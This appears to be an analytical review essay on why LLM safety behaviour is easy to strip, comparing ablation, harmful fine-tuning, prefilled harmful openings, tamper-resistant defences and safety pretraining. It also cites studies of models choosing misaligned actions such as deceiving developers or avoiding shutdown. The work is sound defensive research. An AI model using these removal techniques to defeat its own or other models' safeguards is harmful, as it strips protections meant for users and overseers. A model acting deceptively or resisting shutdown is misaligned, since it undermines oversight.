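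The strength of the effect is uncertain. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that it depends heavily on superficial features of the training data. A few good examples at first seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but this depended largely on differences in answer length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the model misaligned and then well behaved again. Good behavior in tests can also be misleading. *Knowingly Wrong* cites experiments by Dubiński and others in which harmless fine-tuning hid the misalignment from general tests, but it returned when a prompt resembled the original training data.

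### Training a model to resist tampering

If later training undoes safety, perhaps developers can train a model so that it doesn't. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, built a method called TAR to do this. It starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. In each round, the method simulates a fine-tuning attack and measures how unsafe the attacked model becomes. It then adjusts the original parameters so that the same attack would achieve less. With θ for the parameters, the training tries to minimize

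a × (harm after an attack on θ) + b × (ability lost in θ)

where a and b set the balance between the two goals. Without the second term, the method could succeed by filling the model with random numbers, since nobody can misuse a model that doesn't work.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested the method mainly on keeping a model from regaining weapons-related knowledge, and to a lesser extent on refusals. They reported that the safeguards held through hundreds of parameter updates, against as many as 26 attacks, and a later version of the paper raised the figure to 5,000 updates. Most safeguards at the time failed after a handful of updates, so the result seemed to answer the critics.

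Then Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated the tests with the original researchers' code on the published TAR model and a model with a similar defense called RepNoise. They ran each attack five times. For RepNoise, they changed only the order of the training examples, which they shuffled differently for each run. In some conditions, the worst of the five runs made the RepNoise model almost as harmful as a model with no defense. Repeated runs with different random orders also broke TAR.

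Qi and colleagues could reproduce the reported RepNoise results by turning off the shuffling, so the original researchers had measured something real. But an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once, so an average or a single run is the wrong result to report. Small changes to the training program or the wording of the test prompts also made the defenses look much weaker. Qi and colleagues compare good practice to the ratings for safes, where one grade certifies that a safe will withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes, not that it can't be opened. They also describe both methods as early progress that may make some attacks harder.

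Later tests also found that defenses against further training were weak. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and others, which found that papers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training updates, but that the best defenses last only several hundred when outsiders test them. In Hossain and colleagues' own tests, the published TAR version of Llama 3 was somewhat less harmful after the worst attack (0.76 instead of 0.88), but its score on the knowledge test had dropped from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack. They also applied seven defenses to three models each, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful.

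Hossain and colleagues got a more hopeful result when they tuned one of the defenses against a much weaker attack, in which only 2% of the examples were harmful. The defense reduced the harmfulness of a Qwen model after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but that of a Llama base model only from 0.56 to 0.41. Training of this kind may be more useful against accidents and careless data than against people who want to remove the safeguards. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a different approach, filtering dangerous material out of pretraining data, as useful but also "not unbreakable."

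### Safety that survived ablation but not fine-tuning

A defense against one kind of removal may do nothing against another. The clearest example is the main experiment in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, from September 2026. The researchers started with a version of Llama 3 8B whose refusals they had removed by ablation. They then trained it using probes, small classifiers that checked its activations for signs of harmful content. The model received no examples of refusals. It learned to produce answers that the probes rated as harmless, and the researchers kept updating the probes so that the model couldn't just learn to fool them.

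Harmful answers became rare, but the model hardly ever refused. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one version defined a "bomb" as an exceptionally delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers were vague or garbled.

The researchers then tried to remove this new safety behavior, first by ablation and then by fine-tuning on 400 conversations. The table compares the most successful probe-trained Llama with Meta's ordinary chat version. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher means more harmful.

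| Test | Ordinary Llama 3 8B | Probe-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 0.09 → 0.76 | 0.13 → 0.17 |
| Fine-tuning, all harmless | 0.11 → 0.12 | 0.09 → 0.83 |
| Fine-tuning, 20% harmful | 0.11 → 0.86 | 0.09 → 0.66 |

(The starting scores differ slightly between tests because the researchers used two versions of the automatic judge.)

The ordinary model lost its safety behavior when its refusal direction was ablated but largely kept it after harmless fine-tuning. The probe-trained model largely kept its safety behavior after ablation and lost it after harmless fine-tuning. Both models lost it when a fifth of the fine-tuning conversations were harmful. These results are a problem for the critics' fourth link, which holds that safety behavior is fragile because it is separable, since the model whose refusals were easier to separate held up better under harmless fine-tuning.

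The paper suggests an explanation, which it describes as untested. The probe-trained model was still a model without refusals, plus a small change that made it behave safely, and further training may have overridden that change. The amounts of training fit this explanation. The probe training lasted at most 50 updates and the harmless fine-tuning lasted 75, while Meta's chat model had been through far more extensive safety training. If the explanation is right, longer probe training should make the safety last longer, and researchers could test that without changing when the training takes place or who does it.

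## Is the cause the division of teams or the way safety is trained?

The rival explanation is that safety behavior is fragile because safety training is late, brief and narrow, not because teams are divided. Researchers have tested this explanation far more often than the critics' explanation, because retraining a small model is cheap and companies don't reorganize their teams to run experiments.

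### Safety in the first few words

Refusals often begin with the same few words. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave two chat models 330 harmful requests. Llama-2 7B began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma 7B began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

The researchers then tested the base versions of both models. Base Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests and base Gemma to 85.4%. When the researchers started each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the models continue, the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. Pretraining text contains plenty of refusals, so a base model can already continue one. Safety training can therefore prevent most harmful answers by teaching a model only how to begin a refusal.

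This shortcut has a cost, which is easier to see if we split the chance of a harmful answer in two:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful rest, given that opening)

Suppose a base model starts a harmful answer 80% of the time and finishes 90% of the ones it starts. Then 72% of its answers are harmful. If training cuts the chance of starting to 0.1% but doesn't change the chance of finishing, only 0.09% of its answers are harmful. The model now looks safe in any test where it writes its own opening, but it will still finish 90% of the harmful answers that someone else begins.

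To see whether real models were like this, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its base version, token by token, along a set of harmful answers. At each position they computed the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ:

D = Σ p(w) × log(p(w) / q(w))

Here p(w) is the chat model's probability that the next token is w, q(w) is the base model's, and the sum runs over every possible token. D is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. D was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones, so safety training had changed the openings of answers a lot and the rest little. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the chat version of Llama-2 produced harmful text 42% of the time. With the first forty tokens, it did so 57% of the time.

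The same pattern helps explain why fine-tuning on a few harmful examples undoes so much safety training. In one such run, the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates, and the model's predictions changed most at the first few tokens. So the researchers tried fine-tuning in a way that kept predictions for the first five tokens close to the original model's and left later ones much freer to change. The table shows how often Llama-2 gave harmful answers afterward.

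| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary fine-tuning | First five tokens held in place |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Summaries of conversations | 23.4% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% |
| School math | 3.3% | 2.0% |

The model still learned the harmless tasks, though its math score was 37.4% instead of 41.7%. Only whoever runs the fine-tuning can apply this protection, so it could help a company that sells fine-tuning as a service, but someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can leave it out.

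This evidence does not show that post-training changes only how a model speaks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety failures, finds that the evidence is consistent with that idea in selected models but is not enough to establish it.

### Why training stops at the opening

Presumably nobody at Meta or Google intended safety training to affect only the first few words of an answer. Qi and colleagues point out that ordinary training methods don't account for how far into an answer the safety behavior extends. People who write example answers don't start giving instructions for a bomb and then refuse partway through, so the model never sees an example of recovering from a harmful beginning. In reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own answers, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful beginning, so it gets almost no practice at stopping after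 one.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical reason. Training changes a model most where its predictions are wrong. When the model learns from an example answer, the push toward the correct token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave that token. If a base model gives "I" a 1% chance of opening its answer to a harmful request, 1 − p is 0.99. If it gives the right continuation a 95% chance once the answer reads "I'm sorry, but I", 1 − p is only 0.05, so the push is about a twentieth as strong. The model therefore learns very little from the later words of the refusal, because it can already predict them.

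Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this for two common methods, training on example answers and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The proof assumes that the base model becomes almost certain of each next token after the first few. In two base Llama models, the measured probability rose steeply after the opening but leveled off around 0.5, so the effect in real models should be weaker than in the theorem. Still, the effect depends only on the model and the training method, so it would arise however a company divided its teams.

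A safety team can train a model to stop partway through a harmful answer without any say over pretraining. Qi and colleagues took the finished Llama-2 chat model and trained it further on 256 examples in which an answer starts out harmful and then switches to a refusal, mixed with ordinary requests to preserve its usefulness. Given the first forty tokens of a harmful answer, the new model continued harmfully 4.5% of the time, compared with 57% for the original. Its score on a test of general helpfulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Further fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened its safety less than it weakened the original's. Fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo the safety training, though often somewhat less effectively.

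Later methods use other ways to extend the effect of safety training further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training three models in stages, instead of with standard DPO, made them about three times as resistant overall to producing the tokens of unsafe answers. The gain was almost as large between tokens 20 and 100 of the answer. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), a model assesses the request before deciding how to respond, and the training changes that assessment more than the opening words. *SAVeR²* (2026) describes reasoning-based safety training whose effect lasts throughout the answer on harmful requests and stays small on ordinary ones. All three methods change post-training, the stage that critics regard as too late.

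### From repeated openings to a single direction

Token depth is about where in an answer safety training takes effect. Labunets links the same repetitive openings to the refusal direction, and therefore to ablation. The study uses the chat version of Ai2's OLMo 2 with about a billion parameters.

The argument begins with the model's last layer, where a language model compares its activation with a list of numbers for each token it knows. Call the list for token k w(k). The better the activation matches w(k), the more likely the model is to write k next. When an example refusal starts with token r, training pushes the activation by an amount proportional to

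w(r) − Σ p(k) × w(k)

The second term is the average of all the lists, weighted by the probability the model currently gives each word. If every refusal in the training data begins with "I", then w(r) is the same in every example, and training on requests about weapons, fraud and malware pushes the activations in the same direction unless the second term cancels this effect. The pushes go in many directions if refusals begin with many different words.

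Labunets measures this with stable rank, the sum of a table's squared entries divided by the squared strength of its strongest direction. We can apply this measure to the training data with a table that has a row for each refusal and a column for each token in the model's vocabulary. Each row has a 1 in the column of the token that opens the refusal and 0 everywhere else. With N refusals, the squared entries add up to N. No row has a 1 in two columns, so the columns are at right angles and the strongest direction is the fullest column. Its squared strength is c, the number of refusals that start with the most common opening token. The stable rank is therefore N/c, or one divided by the share of refusals that start with that token.

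| Openings of 100 refusals | Share of the commonest | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 100% | 1 |
| 50 the same, 50 all different | 50% | 2 |
| Ten openings, 10 refusals each | 10% | 10 |

Adding varied openings raises the stable rank very little if many refusals still start with a stock phrase. In the middle row, half of the refusals begin alike and the other 50 each have a unique opening, but the stable rank is only 2. Rewording the stock phrase may not help either, since "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "I apologize" normally share the first token "I". If Llama-2's training data resembled its answers in Qi and colleagues' test, the stable rank was at most 1/0.961, or about 1.04.

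This evidence concerns the training data, and the model's activations could in principle look different. Labunets therefore took small training steps on single examples and measured how the activations moved. Training on refusals moved them one way along the refusal direction, while training on compliant answers or random English words moved them the other way. The changes were also concentrated in a few directions, with a stable rank between about 1 and 3 for sets of 60 prompts, close to that of the model's actual refusals. But their main axis matched the refusal direction only partly, with a cosine similarity of 0.56 in the middle layer that mattered most for refusal.

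Ai2 also publishes versions of the model from successive stages of training. The base model rarely refused, and Labunets found no direction in it whose ablation made much difference. A working refusal direction was present after the first stage of post-training and kept nearly the same orientation in later stages. This suggests that post-training created the direction in this model, although the method might have missed another refusal mechanism in the base model.

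In the most direct test, Labunets taught copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, with the refusals split equally among 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 opening tokens. Labunets trained each copy until it refused at least 60% of the questions, then ablated a single direction. Copies that had learned more openings had a higher stable rank and lost fewer refusals. Over the whole course of training, ablation lowered the refusal rate by at most 55 percentage points (22 questions) with 8 openings and 37.5 points (15 questions) with 16.

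Ablation did the most damage around the time the model first reached its highest refusal rate, and did less after further training. Brief training may therefore be a separate weakness from repetitive openings. Because the questions were harmless, the effect can't depend on anything special about safety. A company that trained a model to decline chemistry questions for commercial reasons could end up with the same easily removed behavior.

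The evidence is still thin. Labunets studied one small model, using small sets of English prompts, and trained it only on example answers, not with reinforcement learning. Labunets also tested the ablation on the same prompts used to find the direction. A higher stable rank doesn't necessarily mean that refusal has more independent controls. Joad and colleagues found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, but steering a model with any of them had much the same effect. Some support comes from *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025), which examined versions of a model that learned safety during pretraining and found that those with safety concentrated in a narrow refusal style were vulnerable to ablation.

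### Changing only the training method

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) come closer to isolating the effect of training in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*. They trained each of three base models, with 8 or 9 billion parameters, for safety in three ways with matched settings. In the first, the model learns to imitate example answers. In the second, it learns to imitate answers that begin with reasoning about whether the request is safe. In the third, it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The first number in each table cell is the share of harmful requests that the model answered, many of them disguised with jailbreaks. The second is the share of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that it refused.

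| Safety training | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.5% / 6.0% | 72.1% / 0.4% | 33.3% / 17.2% |
| Imitation | 34.3% / 59.6% | 31.0% / 36.0% | 7.4% / 62.4% |
| Imitation with reasoning | 6.7% / 42.8% | 7.9% / 0.8% | 4.3% / 24.0% |
| Better and worse answers | 1.2% / 34.4% | 0.0% / 31.6% | 3.8% / 32.0% |

The same three people trained all nine models, so team structure can't explain the differences. Llama answered harmful requests almost thirty times as often after plain imitation as after training on pairs. The training method also changed how refusal worked inside Llama and Qwen. The refusal direction was strongest in a band of layers after plain imitation or training on pairs, but built up gradually through the network after training with reasoning.

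Some of the gap may come from the data, since training on pairs required a different selection of prompts. The experiment shows that the training method matters a great deal for the structure and quality of refusals. But it measured jailbreaks and the effects of steering, not how much refusal survives ablation or further training, so it doesn't show how much the method affects the ease of removing refusals.

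Nguyen and colleagues wanted a method that spreads refusal over many components, lets developers strengthen safety without harming the model's abilities, and allows a small edit to correct mistakes. They found no method that did all three. The last two goals are in tension with the critics' complaint, because if a developer can adjust safety without disturbing the rest of the model, the safety behavior is separable.

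### What a divided company might add

A single team that used the same narrow data at the same stage of training would get the same refusals, but how teams are divided may influence which data they use and when.

The division of teams may itself lead to shallow safety training. A safety team that receives a finished model can write examples but can't change pretraining, and it has to finish before the release date. Its managers judge it by how often the model refuses harmful requests in tests, and stock refusals do well on those. Nobody is responsible for measuring whether the refusals would survive someone else's fine-tuning. Deeper methods can also raise the other team's running costs. The models that Nguyen and colleagues trained to reason about safety, for example, write more before they answer, and a safety team with no say over those costs may not get permission to use such a method.

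Safety behavior can also end up easy to remove when there is no separate safety team. Every developer finds it easier to fix refusals in post-training than to repeat pretraining. Even the people who care most about the product can see reasons to keep refusals short and consistent. Standard training methods add to the problem by concentrating on the opening words of a response. A merged team might train safety this way without noticing.

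If teams affect fragility only through the training they choose, a simple formula gives the size of their effect:

effect of dividing teams = (how much more often divided companies train narrowly) × (how much more often narrow training gives fragile refusals)

Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of companies with divided teams and 70% of those with united teams train safety narrowly, and that refusals are fragile at 90% of companies that train narrowly and 50% of those that train broadly. Refusals would then be fragile at 86% of divided companies and 78% of united ones, a difference of 0.2 × 0.4, or 8 percentage points. Switching from narrow to broad training would lower a company's chance of fragile refusals by 40 points, whether its teams were divided or united. The critics could therefore be right that division does harm, even if merging the teams would do little to fix it.

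The experiments above concern only the second factor in the formula. Nobody has measured the first, so the only evidence is the few cases that developers have disclosed, which give the critics little support. Ai2 does not present a separate safety team, yet Labunets found concentrated refusals in its model. DeepSeek does not present one either, and it used harmlessness rewards only in the last 400 steps. The remedy that Qi and colleagues tested needed 256 examples and no access to pretraining, so a separate safety team could have applied it on its own if it had a reason to test for the problem.

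### Differences between developers

If team structure mattered a lot, models from different developers might respond differently to the same removal test. The most careful comparison of this kind is Young's *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), though it was designed to compare older models with newer ones. Young tried to remove refusal from five pairs of open-weight models, using the same nominal budget for all ten. Each pair had an earlier and a later release from the same developer. An automatic judge counted how many of 972 harmful prompts each model still refused. Only 44 of these prompts were the same as, or close to, prompts in the dataset used for the removal.

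The table gives the newer model's refusal rate minus the older one's, in percentage points. A positive number means the newer model refused more.

| Pair | Before removal | After ablating directions | After another method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, large | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen, small | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

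Newer models did not consistently keep more of their refusals. When Young ablated directions, the newer OLMo kept far more of its refusals than the older one, but it did not under the other method. In Gemma, the other method removed refusals much more effectively from the newer model. The results also depended on the prompts. Under ablation, the newer Gemma refused slightly more than the older one overall, but the increase came entirely from requests for malicious code, and on the public test sets the newer model refused less.

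Chance accounts for some of the variation. When Young repeated the removal on the small Qwen pair with a different random starting point, refusal rates typically changed by about 9 points, and the 14-point difference under the other method disappeared. The large models had only one run each. Of the differences after removal, only OLMo's 37-point increase stood out from the noise under both of Young's noise estimates. Young names Labunets' mechanism as a possible cause, since more varied refusals in the newer OLMo would produce such an increase, but did not measure stable rank.

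Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026), in *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, studied more models, but less carefully. They ablated refusal in 24 open models from ten developers and found that the type of safety training and the model's architecture predicted the loss of refusals better than size did. This is only weak evidence for the training explanation. The three work for a security company that wants models without refusals for authorized hacking tests, and they detected refusals by searching for stock phrases. Developers also tend to have their own training methods, so an apparent effect of the method could come from other differences between developers, including how they organize their staff.

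Models from the same developer can differ widely, and these differences are more telling. In Hadetskyi and colleagues' tests, one of Google's Gemma models lost refusals on every topic, while another lost them mainly on some. In Young's results, the gap between the two OLMo models is larger than most gaps between developers. Team structure might have changed between releases, but the developer alone can't explain such large differences between its own models.

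Neither study measured team structure. Models from different developers, and even successive releases from the same one, also differ in architecture, size, pretraining data and post-training, and any of these could affect how well a removal method works. For example, some models in Young's study rescale each layer's output in a way that restores part of an ablated direction. There are also far too few companies to rule out chance. Young's models come from four developers, and if two of them had divided teams and two had united ones, the divided pair would have the two most fragile sets of models by chance one time in six.

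Closed models are missing because outsiders can't ablate them. This excludes Claude and the main GPT models, which come from two of the companies whose safety teams the critics have most in mind. Google is a partial exception because it has named safety teams and also releases open models, but studying one company that has such teams can't show what effect they have.

### A study that could separate the causes

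An experiment on training alone could build on Nguyen and colleagues' design. Researchers would start from one unfinished model and vary whether refusals open in one way or many, whether safety training is short or long, and whether it comes at the end or throughout. Each of the eight combinations should have several runs, because Young's results varied so much between repeats. Testers who don't know which model is which would then run the same ablation and fine-tuning tests on all of them and check that the models keep their other abilities. This would show how much each feature of training affects how easily safety behavior can be removed, and whether safety training at the end is still easy to remove when it is long and varied.

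To measure the effect of team structure, researchers would have to assign it themselves. They could recruit several dozen small groups and give each the same partly trained model, computing budget and deadline. They would randomly assign each group to work as one team with a shared goal or as two teams with separate leaders, one responsible for capability and one for safety. Both kinds of group must be free to train safety at any point. If the divided groups had to wait until the capability team had finished, the experiment couldn't show whether dividing the teams leads them to train safety late.

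The first step would be to compare the groups' training plans. If divided groups choose later, shorter or more repetitive safety training, then division pushes companies toward such training. An engineer from outside the groups would then rerun every plan from the same starting model. If safety behavior were as easy to remove from the reruns as from the originals, the teams would matter only through the plans they wrote. If it were easier to remove from the divided groups' models than from reruns of their plans, something else must have gone wrong, such as a capability team continuing to train the model after the safety team had finished its tests.

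Small groups working for a few weeks differ from a company like OpenAI, and paying several dozen groups would be expensive. AI agents could replace the staff at much lower cost, as in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiment with Claude, but agents may not compete for budgets or guard their areas of responsibility the way departments do.

OpenAI could also run the same removal tests on its models from before and after its July 2026 merger of safety and research, and publish only the rates. A company that kept its structure over the same period could do the same, which would help separate the effect of the merger from general progress in safety training. Even then, the rates would mean little without an account of how OpenAI's safety training had changed, because its training was speeding up during those months.

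## Is safety harder to remove when it is built in from pretraining?

Researchers have partly tested whether the timing of safety training matters. They pretrained small models on text that included safety material, gave them the usual post-training, and checked how much of the safety behavior survived ablation or further training. It usually survived better than in ordinary models. But these models were also trained on far more safety material, and more kinds of it, so the earlier timing may not be the reason.

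### What goes into the text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) built SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, by changing its pretraining text. Automatic classifiers scored web pages for harm from 0 to 5. Pages scoring 0 went into the training text unchanged. Another language model rewrote pages scoring 1 to 3 and added context. For example, a page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynchings were.

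The researchers turned pages scoring 4 or 5 into dialogues in which one person makes a harmful request and the other declines and explains why. They then rewrote the dialogues as articles on the same moral points, and they call these articles moral education.

They also scattered a special tag through harmful passages so that the model would learn to predict the tag near harmful text. When the model generates an answer, a procedure called SafeBeam follows several possible continuations at once, checks how likely the tag is after each, and discards the half where the tag is most likely.

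### What each ingredient added

For comparison, Maini and colleagues pretrained a model of the same size on ordinary web text. All the models then went through nearly the same safety post-training and refused almost every harmful request. Differences appeared only after the researchers fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

| Pretraining text | Attack success rate after math fine-tuning |
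|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages scoring 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% |
| Moral education added | 20.0% |
| Tags added | 8.4% |

Keeping only the safest pages raised the rate slightly. Maini and colleagues think this is because a model that never sees harmful material can't learn how to respond to it. Each addition that taught the model something about harm then lowered the rate.

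The rate was about 8% when the tags were in the pretraining text and about 30% when the researchers introduced them only in post-training. This is the paper's most direct comparison of early and late safety training, but the early version also gave the model vastly more examples of the tag. The 8% rate depends on SafeBeam too. *Beyond Safe Data* reports that SafeLM's tags are much less effective without SafeBeam, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave it out.

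The paper is inconsistent about whether SafeLM refuses too much. Its introduction mentions "modest impacts on helpfulness via over-refusal", but safety pretraining didn't increase refusals in a test with 300 harmless requests on sensitive topics.

A larger drawback of safety pretraining may be weaker general ability. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, SafeLM averaged 27.4% on four tests of knowledge and reasoning, while SmolLM2, a standard model of the same size, averaged 48.0% after the same post-training. The paper counts this gap against safety pretraining, but I doubt that the safety material caused most of it, because Maini and colleagues' own model trained on ordinary web text was about as weak. On a general knowledge test where guessing gives 25%, that model scored 27.4% and SafeLM scored 28.8%.

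### Which ingredients survived ablation

Maini and colleagues published versions of their model trained on different data, and *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* tested six of them by removing one direction from their activations. The versions trained on ordinary text or only on the safest pages lost many refusals. So did the version with rewritten pages alone, which had refused harmful requests most often before the removal. Adding either tags or refusal examples to the rewritten pages made the loss much smaller, and the version with all three lost the least.

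The paper concludes that safety based on refusals alone is easy to remove, but none of the six versions had refusals without rewritten pages, and the version with both held up fairly well. The conclusion would fit Labunets' finding about repetitive refusals. Still, the evidence better supports the paper's broader suggestion that safety is harder to remove when it is built from several kinds of material instead of one.

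Each model answered only 100 requests, 50 of them harmful. If a model refuses 80% of the harmful requests, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, so small differences between versions may be due to chance. The attack may also have been weak. It had no effect on a Qwen 3 model's refusals, although Winninger made three of the four Qwen 3 models answer most harmful requests by removing up to five directions. A stronger attack might have defeated the full SafeLM recipe too.

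### A running check on the text

*Beyond Safe Data* proposes adding safety verdicts to the pretraining text. These are somewhat like SafeLM's tags, but each one judges the passage just before it. A small classifier adds a verdict about every 100 words, and the text ends after an "Unsafe" verdict, so the model learns to stop when it has written something harmful. The researchers pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of this text and kept the same format in post-training.

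The model with verdicts was compared with SafeLM and with a standard model that had ordinary safety post-training. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, SafeLM and the standard model both answered more than 75% of harmful requests, and SafeLM still answered more than 60% with SafeBeam. The model with verdicts answered 7% after the same fine-tuning, and none after fine-tuning on school math.

These results depend on a company controlling the fine-tuning. The researchers mixed a few of the original post-training examples into the new data and made the model start each answer with a verdict. Someone fine-tuning an open-weight model can skip both measures, and without them the attack success rate rose to 20.75% after training on math and 79.5% after training on harmful data. Verdicts in pretraining could protect a fine-tuning service but offer little protection against someone who has downloaded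 the model and wants to remove its safety behavior.

A comparison model learned to write verdicts only in post-training. It held up about as well under math fine-tuning but lost the habit sooner under harmful fine-tuning. It caught 80% of unsafe answers, while the model that started earlier caught 91%. But the model that started earlier also had much more practice, as with SafeLM's tags.

### Does safety training have to come early?

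*Alignment Pretraining* comes closer to separating timing from amount. It studies how an AI assistant behaves when it could do something wrong itself, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. For some models, they added synthetic stories, articles and other documents about AI systems, which made up about 1% of the total. They gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned action. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

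| Pretraining text | Scenarios covered by the synthetic documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples helped even in scenarios the documents didn't cover. They also helped more than removing text about AI, which agrees with Maini and colleagues' result for filtering. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had seen good examples. The good examples lowered average scores on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 points.

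The researchers then tried adding the good examples only at the end of pretraining, using a tenth as many. After post-training, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for one that had seen good examples throughout, so most of the benefit didn't depend on an early start. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* found that the best time to start depended on the decoding method. With ordinary decoding, safety held up best under math fine-tuning when the safety material started after about 20% of pretraining, while with SafeBeam it was best to start immediately.

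Behavior learned in pretraining isn't always hard to remove. The model that had seen documents about misaligned AI behaved worst before post-training but better than the ordinary model afterward. The researchers suggest that post-training may correct bad behavior more easily when the model has already learned to represent it. They also found that good examples in pretraining did not protect a model from emergent misalignment, the broad bad behavior that can follow training on a narrow task.

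### Copying safety from another model

A company may not have to repeat pretraining to get these benefits. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, researchers used SafeLM as a teacher for models whose own pretraining had been standard. The student model writes an answer to a safety prompt, and at each token the training compares its predictions with SafeLM's. With p for the student's predictions and q for the teacher's, the training minimizes

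0.7 × (sum of D(p, q) over the student's answer) + 0.3 × (error on ordinary instructions)

where D is the KL divergence. (Students from another model family needed a different measure, because they split text into different tokens.) The second term keeps the student useful. The table shows the average attack success rate on four sets of harmful requests before and after fine-tuning on school math.

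| Student | Ordinary safety post-training | Taught by SafeLM |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion parameters | 2.6% → 14.2% | 0.2% → 5.2% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.6% → 18.7% | 1.7% → 11.6% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.5% → 16.7% | 0.4% → 11.9% |

SafeLM's own rate rose only from 0.2% to 0.8%, so some of its robustness didn't carry over, especially to the Llama models. The smallest student kept its general ability, averaging 48.2% on the four tests. Two controls suggest that both the teacher and the method mattered. The rate after fine-tuning was above 15% when the teacher had only ordinary safety post-training, or when the student learned from SafeLM's answers instead of its own answers.

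The advantage shrank when some of the later fine-tuning data was harmful. When a tenth of the examples were harmful, the taught SmolLM2 answered 51.0% of a different set of requests, compared with 57.4% for the ordinary version. When a fifth or more were harmful, the two were about equally unsafe. SafeLM remained safer, answering 23.2% when a fifth were harmful and 40.8% when two fifths were.

These students learned safety after pretraining, which critics expect to make it fragile, but they still kept more of it than models with ordinary safety training. A separate safety team could use this method on a finished model. The team would need a teacher pretrained for safety, but the teacher can be much smaller than the student.

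### Withholding knowledge

The methods described so far all teach a model how to behave. Filtering the pretraining data can also keep the model from learning how to do something dangerous. To undo this, an attacker has to teach the model the missing knowledge, because there is no safety part to remove.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by removing text about weapons-related biology from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. One filtered model answered 33.9% of multiple-choice questions on the subject correctly, compared with 43.6% for an unfiltered model and 25% for guessing. It scored only one point lower than the unfiltered model on a general knowledge test. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

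The researchers then trained the filtered models on scientific papers about the missing subject. The models resisted learning it for up to 10,000 updates and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the best post-training defenses. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly undid a post-training defense meant to suppress the same knowledge. The researchers acknowledge that anyone able to run a hundred updates can probably run thousands. They expect good training data to be harder to get, since a set of fairly harmless stand-in questions and papers cost over $200,000 to make.

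Filtering does not stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When the researchers put a relevant passage in front of each question, the filtered models answered the questions well. The post-training defense held up better because it disrupts how the model processes the subject, even in text it has just received. No combination of defenses withstood both a supplied passage and further training. A model that can search the web may therefore find much of what its developer filtered out, although the person using it could often run the same search.

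Filtering is less useful against bad behavior. O'Brien and colleagues retested a filtered model from Maini and colleagues' project and found it only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning than an unfiltered one, and more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of harmful answers. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts found in relatively few documents, but not for tendencies such as trying to help with any request, which a model can have without reading any particular document.

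A model may also work out dangerous facts from harmless ones. *Beyond Safe Data* tests this in an artificial world of drugs and their effects. Saying that a drug causes heart failure counts as harmless there, since patients need to know about side effects, but naming a drug for someone who wants to cause heart failure counts as harmful. A small model trained on data with every harmful statement filtered out still gave harmful answers 43.2% of the time after harmless fine-tuning. Filtering out the side effects too brought this rate close to zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73% to 54%.

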